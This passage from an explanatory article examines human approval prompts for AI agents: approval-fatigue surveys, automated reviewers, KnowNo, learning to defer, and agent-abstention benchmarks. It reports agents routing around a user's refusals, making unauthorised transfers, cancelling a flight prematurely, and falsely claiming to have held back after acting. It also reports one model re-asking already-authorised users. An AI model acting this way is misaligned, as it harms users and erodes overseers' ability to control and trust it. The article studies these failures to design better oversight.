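For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

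Almost half of the survey respondents believe they read carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The two groups are different, and the respondents had real projects to protect. But people also tend to overestimate their own diligence, so the survey is better evidence of what makes them attentive than of how attentive they are.

Encouragingly, about three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6 percent said they take more care when a request is unexpected. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the result. One was wary of deletions, preferred to do any necessary ones himself, and kept backups. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse the action, and how.

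Nearly everyone in the survey (98.1 percent) was more willing to grant read-only permission. Reading some data, such as passwords, can also do lasting harm, and 61.7 percent said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

An interviewee also said that after he refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, it stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Auto mode deliberately has the agent look for an alternative after a block, which is useful if the objection was only to that command. But if the manager of the warehouse firm refuses to let an agent delete a customer's record, she probably doesn't want it to overwrite the record with blanks either. A prompt could let people choose between refusing the command and refusing the result it would achieve.

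### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to ask only about irreversible actions. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need approval for eight of them. Mistakes in identifying irreversible actions would raise the number of requests to about 47, if error rates were like those in Yan's labelling test. The person answering could still give each request far more time than if there were 1,000.

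The evidence that asking her less often improves her answers is weaker than the argument for it. Turan assumed the effect, Anthropic's early and late testers were different people, and in Yan's experiment the group with fewer prompts was no more careful. Even if her catch rate stays the same, asking less often saves the time she would have spent on requests that didn't matter.

Vendors' advice on when to ask for approval is not always consistent. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. But its suggested baseline requires one person's approval even for low-risk changes, which could mean hundreds of prompts a day from a programming agent. Another page of Amazon's guidance lets agents make low-risk, reversible changes without approval. That rule is better, provided somebody will notice a mistake in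 time to undo it.

Standing rules can also reduce prompts if they settle whether an action is allowed. AWS recommends limiting each permission to a specific command or resource, and requiring people to renew permissions for riskier actions. Yan suggests software could learn from repeated answers and propose narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to a particular colleague. Salerno and colleagues caution that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A user who has clicked "yes" 40 times without reading will probably approve a proposed rule without reading it too. The software could propose the rule the next morning, away from other prompts, and list the actions the rule would have allowed last week.

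### Asking about a whole job

People seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The comparison isn't a fair test of attention, because people also reject plans when they prefer a different approach, and nobody hid dangerous steps in the plans to test users. Still, users see a plan while they are thinking about what they want, whereas a request to approve a single command often interrupts them when they are thinking about something else.

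Grouping also lets her see combinations of steps. If the invoice agent had submitted its plan to copy raw rows into a file and send that file to the auditor, the problem would have been obvious. But the agent made that plan only after it read the planted instructions. Approving a plan therefore protects the user only if software compares each later action with what she approved and asks again about any difference. The warehouse's manager could approve the deletion of 40 listed records, and the software would stop the agent if it tried to delete a 41st.

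Long jobs may need more than one such request. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of once at the end. By the end, an early error may have spoiled everything after it.

### Showing the reviewer more

The results for the four approval screens suggest that a better display can raise the catch rate. Volunteers caught 45 percent of violations with the short description and 76 percent with the ledger, but their refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 8 percent to 14 percent. Under the assumptions of the irreversible example, asking would be worth about $2.80 per action with the short description and $6.10 with the ledger, even with the additional wrong refusals. These estimates assume that each request costs $2 on both screens, although people took twice as long with the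 ledger.

People can spend that extra time on eight requests a day but not on several hundred, so a fuller screen only makes sense with fewer prompts. The screen may also become less effective once people have seen it many times, and a study of 12 decisions per person is too short to test that.

Sources disagree about whether to show reviewers the agent's reasoning. AWS recommends storing it for the reviewer along with the proposed action and its possible consequences. Anthropic withholds it from the automated reviewer, and Hossain and colleagues build their screen from recorded events alone. Withholding the reasoning seems safer when approving a single action, because a plausible explanation can persuade a tired person as easily as a model. The reasoning is more useful to someone investigating afterwards.

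### Letting software look first

If the August figures are roughly right, an automated reviewer catches far more openly dangerous commands than a person clicking through prompts, and it isn't affected by fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, having a person also check whatever the software let through would have added almost nothing. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

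Asking a person is more useful when she knows something the software doesn't. Auto mode's typical error suggests this might be whether she agreed to an action, since the model could recognize the danger but misjudged her consent. The software could ask her about everything the quick first filter flags. In the March tests, that filter missed 6.6 percent of the 52 real cases, compared with 17 percent for the full review. But it also flagged 850 of every 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 40 for the full review, and that many prompts would bring the fatigue back. Asking her only about flagged actions that are also irreversible would keep most of the benefit with far fewer prompts.

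Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. Their monitoring program returns one of three results: allowed, violation, or unknown because part of the record is missing. As an automatic gate, it reduced one simulated agent's unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed harmless jobs fell only from 104 to 100. But when the records were incomplete, blocking every unknown case cut the completion rate for harmless jobs to 76.7 percent. They suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

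Under any arrangement, a firm can measure its reviewers the way Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally inserting a request for a bad action that won't run even if approved. If the manager refuses 12 of 20 such requests, her catch rate is probably between 36 and 81 percent, which is imprecise but well above the 22 percent below which asking isn't worthwhile. If she refuses only one, the firm needs a different safeguard. The planted requests should resemble mistakes the agent really makes, and the firm should tell her in advance that some of the requests she sees will be tests, which may keep her reading them.

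## Systems that learn when to ask for help

Even a very clear approval prompt can't help with an action that the agent never asks about. Magentic-UI's guard chooses which actions to ask about by their type and how hard they are to undo. Other systems learn from examples when to ask, so a routine deletion can go ahead while an unusual one waits for a person's approval.

### A robot with two bowls to choose from

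*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo with the example of a kitchen robot told to put the bowl in the microwave. There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo should ask which bowl the person means, but proceed without asking when an instruction is clear.

A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and software adds option E for a step not on the list. The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against steps that take more words to describe.

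Language models are often confident and wrong, so the robot can't take these scores at face value. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold using examples with known answers. Suppose the designers accept a wrong choice in at most 20 percent of tasks and have nine examples. (The figures are invented.)

1. They look up the score that the model gave to the correct step in each example. In order, the scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
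2. They set the threshold at 0.30, which keeps the correct step in eight of the nine examples.
3. In a new task, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, it picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

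The threshold works because the correct step in a tenth task of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It scores below 0.30 only if it lands in one of the bottom two, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. In general, with N examples and an acceptable error rate ε, the threshold has to keep the correct step in ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up.

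The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because the system then asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled. It still met the target but needed help in 86 percent of tasks, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM 2.

In an office kitchen, a robot using PaLM 2 chose a correct plan in 62 percent of tasks without help and in 87 percent with KnowNo. A simpler method that used the model's probabilities without adjusting them did equally well, but the robot asked for help in 81 percent of tasks, compared with 67 percent with KnowNo. When the robot sorted toy food by a person's preferences, which took several steps, it asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials.

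Those language models are long out of date, and newer ones should need less help. The method works with any model that produces scores. Many later tests, such as Cui and colleagues' benchmark for robots, instead let the model decide when to ask for help.

KnowNo's guarantee is less useful for irreversible actions, because it is an average over all tasks and counts every error equally. A 15 percent error rate may be fine for sorting toy food, but not for deciding which bowl goes in the microwave. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula requires at least 999 labelled examples. With fewer, KnowNo keeps every option, so the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 simple examples in about an hour and a half, so labelling a thousand is manageable for a common job, but few firms have a thousand examples of an emergency.

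The guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble the examples, that the person always answers correctly, and that the robot has an accurate description of the scene. If its vision software wrongly reports two plastic bowls, the robot may have no reason to ask.

### Learning what the person gets wrong

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, dropped the assumption that the person is always right. (Mozannar later worked on Magentic-UI.) In their setting, a system sees a case, such as a chest X-ray, and either gives its own answer or defers to a human expert. They measure the loss of the two together:

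L(h, r) = E[1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1}]

Here x is a case, y its correct answer, h(x) the system's answer and m the expert's. The system defers when r(x) = 1. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore the share of cases that end in a wrong answer, whether from the system or the expert. Designers can add a penalty for using the expert's time.

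To minimize this loss, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best answer. A system that asks only when its own confidence is low would choose wrongly in both of the following cases. If the warehouse's agent is 70 percent sure that an invoice is genuine, and the manager judges invoices like it correctly only 60 percent of the time, the agent gains nothing by asking her and should find a better source. If the agent is 97 percent sure that a customer has no open dispute, but the manager knows her customers and is right 99.5 percent of the time, it should ask her, provided a mistake would do enough harm to justify taking her time.

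Counting wrong answers gives a computer little to work with in training, because a small change to the system usually leaves the count the same. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer and train the system to minimise

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} log p(defer),

where p is the probability that the system gives to each answer. The first term rewards the correct answer. The second rewards deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right. They prove that the best possible solution to this easier problem follows the same rule for when to defer.

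Training the system on the task first and then comparing its confidence with the expert's record isn't enough when the system has limited data or a simple design. Such a system can't learn everything, and it does best to concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong. In 200 simulated trials with an expert who was strong on only one of two groups, a system trained with a version of the new loss was right 6.4 percentage points more often than one trained first and compared afterwards.

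Another test used small photographs and a simulated person with the error rates of real online workers. This person was right 95.2 percent of the time overall, 91.0 percent on cats and 97.8 percent on horses. Together, the system and the person were right 96.3 percent of the time. The system answered about half of the cases itself and got 99.2 percent of those right.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) finds that several loss functions built on this one do not guarantee that training will find a perfect division of labour, even when the system is capable of it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on choosing among several experts, handling incomplete records of their answers and controlling their workloads.

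The main obstacle to using the method for approvals is obtaining those records. A firm would need many past requests for which it knows both the manager's answer and the right one. It will have plenty for ordinary invoices but hardly any for forged ones. The manager may also catch fewer mistakes as the day goes on. A system that had learned from her early answers would then rely too much on her later ones, unless its designers included the number of recent prompts in the description of each case.

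### When one mistake is final

KnowNo and learning to defer both use examples collected beforehand. An agent in an unfamiliar job has to learn as it goes, and most learning algorithms do this by trying everything and making up for their mistakes later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one untried action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward. The agent can't find out which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice, but someone who already knows could tell it.

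An earlier paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyzes how much a mentor can help. In each of T rounds, the agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, high. This is much harder than keeping the average high, because an agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

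The agent never observes how close it came to disaster, so it can learn only from the mentor. To avoid asking every time, it has to apply her answers to similar situations. The paper assumes that this is nearly safe:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, π(x) is the action the mentor would take in x, and ‖x − x′‖ measures how different two situations are. The constant L limits how much this probability can fall when the agent copies the mentor's action from the other situation.

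Even with this assumption, catastrophe in general becomes almost certain over time in the worst case if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero. This is true even if the mentor would always have avoided the catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one group from an answer about another. It has to guess in every group it hasn't asked about, and each wrong guess adds a little risk, which accumulates over many rounds.

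The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. (Formally, her policy must belong to a known class with limited complexity, by one of two standard measures.) The paper's algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and relies more on those that have matched the mentor's choices. It occasionally asks her for help at random, which limits how often it goes wrong. It also asks before taking an action if the situation is too different from every recorded one in which she chose that action, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

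The warehouse's agent, for example, could delete another eight-year-old record of a customer with no open invoices, because the manager has already demonstrated deleting such records. If the next record were the first to belong to a hospital, the agent would ask for help.

Over time, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds. If n numbers describe each situation and all situations stay within a fixed range, the expected shortfall in safety over T rounds is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, which eventually shrinks towards zero. The number of questions is at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T.

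It can take a very long time, though. Halving the guaranteed rate of questions takes about 64 times as many rounds with n = 1, and about four trillion times as many with n = 10, ignoring the logarithm. These are upper limits, and a real agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The list of candidate policies can also be impractically long. Covering a moderately complex class (one with a VC dimension of 10) to within 1 percent could take as many as 10³⁶ policies.

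The 2025 paper extends the result to agents whose actions change the situations they face later, and which must both avoid disaster and do their job well. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help still falls towards zero. The few earlier guarantees of this kind that relied on a helper assumed a limited number of possible situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

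### What the theorems need from the mentor

The mentor in these papers answers immediately, never tires and never changes her mind. She also demonstrates the right action, which is more informative than approving or refusing the agent's proposal. She doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is only relative to her, so if she would eventually cause a catastrophe, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a job if no available mentor is almost always safe at it.

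Approval fatigue can affect what these agents learn. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An agent that learned from them would learn to treat such commands as safe and stop asking about them, so a tired reviewer's mistakes would continue even after she stopped reviewing the commands.

The assumption about similar situations can fail too. A request to delete a harmless test volume would have looked almost the same as the one that deleted PocketOS's live database, so an agent that compared the text of the requests would have considered the situation familiar. To tell them apart, it would have had to compare what each volume was for, and PocketOS's agent got that wrong.

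### Can current agents tell when to stop?

The theorems describe agents with a built-in rule for asking. Most commercial agents instead rely heavily on what a language model learned in training. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models recognise that they should stop, either to refuse or to ask for clarification.

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, shops and other settings where the agent can use tools. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs only in one way, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, and there the agent should stop. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25 percent.

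| Model | Acted when it should | Stopped when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 passed 52.5 percent of pairs. All of these models have successors, so the scores may understate what the best agents can do now. But more capable models aren't necessarily better at stopping. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better at stopping, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at stopping. On a given pair, a model that completed the first task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second.

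The models did best when they lacked a tool they needed (67 percent of pairs on average) and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted (28 percent). They declined about as often in tasks that involved sending, deleting or altering something (63 percent) as in tasks that only called for a report (62 percent). An agent like this can't be the only safeguard for irreversible actions, because it doesn't seem to treat such actions differently.

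Sometimes an agent stopped too late. In one task the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, which would have left a real traveller with no flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

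In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those that called for stopping, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten such tasks that involved changing something. Agents simply went ahead more often (19.7 percent), but a false claim makes later correction harder, because a user who believes the agent did nothing won't look for anything to undo and may find out too late to reverse the action. Firms should therefore check an agent's report against the log of its tool calls.

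In another 17.8 percent of runs, the agent held back without making that clear. This does no direct harm, but the user may assume the job is finished.

Language models wrote the tasks and built the simulated settings, and GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged the agents' final answers. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98 percent of them well designed. Each agent tried each task only once. Half of the tasks called for stopping, a far larger share than in ordinary work, so the overall scores don't measure how often an agent will go wrong in daily use.

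### Pausing as part of the job

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that agents fail to pause partly because developers reward them for carrying on. In one well-known benchmark, an agent that correctly guesses a record number missing from its task gets the same score as one that checked the number first. In others, an agent that stops to ask may run out of turns and get no credit. The paper also cites a finding that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. Companies create the same incentive when they measure their products by how many tasks they complete and how few turns they take.

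They propose treating a pause as a correct result when something specific is missing, and distinguish three cases. If the agent is told to "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" and the firm employs two Sarahs, it should ask which one. If it has restarted a server but can't tell whether the restart worked, it should run one limited check and hand over to a person if the check fails. If an action would commit the firm to something that nobody has clearly approved, it should prepare the action, state the details and wait for approval. In each case the agent names what is missing, which is much more useful to the person answering than a general "Are you sure?"

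The test used 120 risky requests that called for a pause and 24 requests that the user had already authorised. The models worked with no guidance on pausing, with a few written instructions, or with software that checked every tool call for missing details, uncertain results and approval. To check for approval, a separate AI model read the conversation but not the agent's reasoning. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of risky requests that the agent or the software stopped, and the second is the share of authorised requests that the agent completed without asking again.

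| Model | No guidance | Written instructions | Software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% and 79% | 83% and 4% | 90% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% and 29% | 76% and 8% | 90% and 79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% and 71% | 78% and 79% | 90% and 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% and 46% | 82% and 63% | 91% and 92% |

The written instructions were mild, for example telling the model to try to make sure the user really wanted a sensitive operation. But they led GPT-4o to ask again in nearly every case where the user had already confirmed. Other models given the same instructions didn't have this problem, so a firm can't predict an instruction's effect without testing it on the model it uses.

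The software checks stopped more of the risky requests in all seven models tested. The evidence that they also made the agents easier to use is weaker. The test had only 24 authorised requests, so each one changes the score by about four percentage points, and many were rewordings of the same few situations. The agents with software checks also had an extra written instruction not to ask again once the user had said yes. That instruction may explain much of the improvement over written instructions alone, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

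### Written guidance and learned judgment

Companies also write general guidance for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec both urge caution before actions that are destructive or hard to undo. Because the companies use these documents in training, their models learn when to pause partly from written guidance.

Written guidance has some advantages over a threshold or learned weights. A manager can read it, disagree with it and change it the same day. It can cover events that have never happened, for which KnowNo would have no examples. It can also give the reason for a rule, which may help a model apply the rule to a case the writer didn't foresee.

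But nobody knows what error rate a written instruction such as "be careful with deletions" will produce, whereas KnowNo's designers can choose a rate, such as 15 or 5 percent, and calculate the threshold for it. A session can also lose an instruction entirely, as Summer Yue's did. Learned habits don't disappear in this way, though they are harder to inspect.

Written rules and learned ones work best for different parts of the decision. The warehouse's owner can write down that no agent may erase a customer's record during a lawsuit, because that is a choice about what the firm wants. Testing on past invoices is a better way to settle how similar a new invoice must be to earlier ones before the agent can pay it without asking.

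### The agent that is wrong decides whether to ask

Written guidance and learned judgment both rely on the agent noticing that something is unclear, risky or unfamiliar, but the mistakes that most need a reviewer are often the ones it hasn't noticed. Even when it notices a problem, it may not stop. In Liu and colleagues' tests, when the problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the agents' failures to stop came after a tool had returned the warning sign.

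Suppose an agent asks for approval before 59 percent of its mistakes and 19 percent of its sound actions, roughly the averages in that benchmark. A manager who catches 60 percent of the mistakes she sees would then catch only 35 percent of all the agent's mistakes. Under the approval rule, letting this agent choose when to ask is worth $6.22 per action in the earlier example of an irreversible action, compared with $7.50 for asking every time.

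The difference is surprisingly small, because the manager receives only about a fifth as many requests. If fewer requests raised her catch rate from 60 to 71 percent, letting the agent choose when to ask would work as well as asking every time. So letting agents choose can be reasonable, even when they miss two mistakes in five. But the calculation assumes that they miss large and small mistakes equally often, and an average is a poor guide for a firm that one bad deletion could ruin.

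Designers can make the decision to ask for help depend less on the agent. Conformal prediction partly does this because people choose the examples and the acceptable error rate, but the scores still come from the model. The separate model in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's experiment is harder to mislead than the agent because it never reads the agent's reasoning, although a poorly worded conversation could confuse both. Software that checks whether a required field is empty doesn't need to judge the request, but it can't detect a wrong account number.

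A firm can also let the agent ask for approval more often than the rules require, but never less often. Software would hold every permanent deletion for approval, however confident the agent was, and the agent could ask about anything else that seemed odd. If the agent learned badly when to ask, the manager would get some unnecessary requests and miss some useful ones, but the agent still couldn't permanently delete a customer's record without approval.
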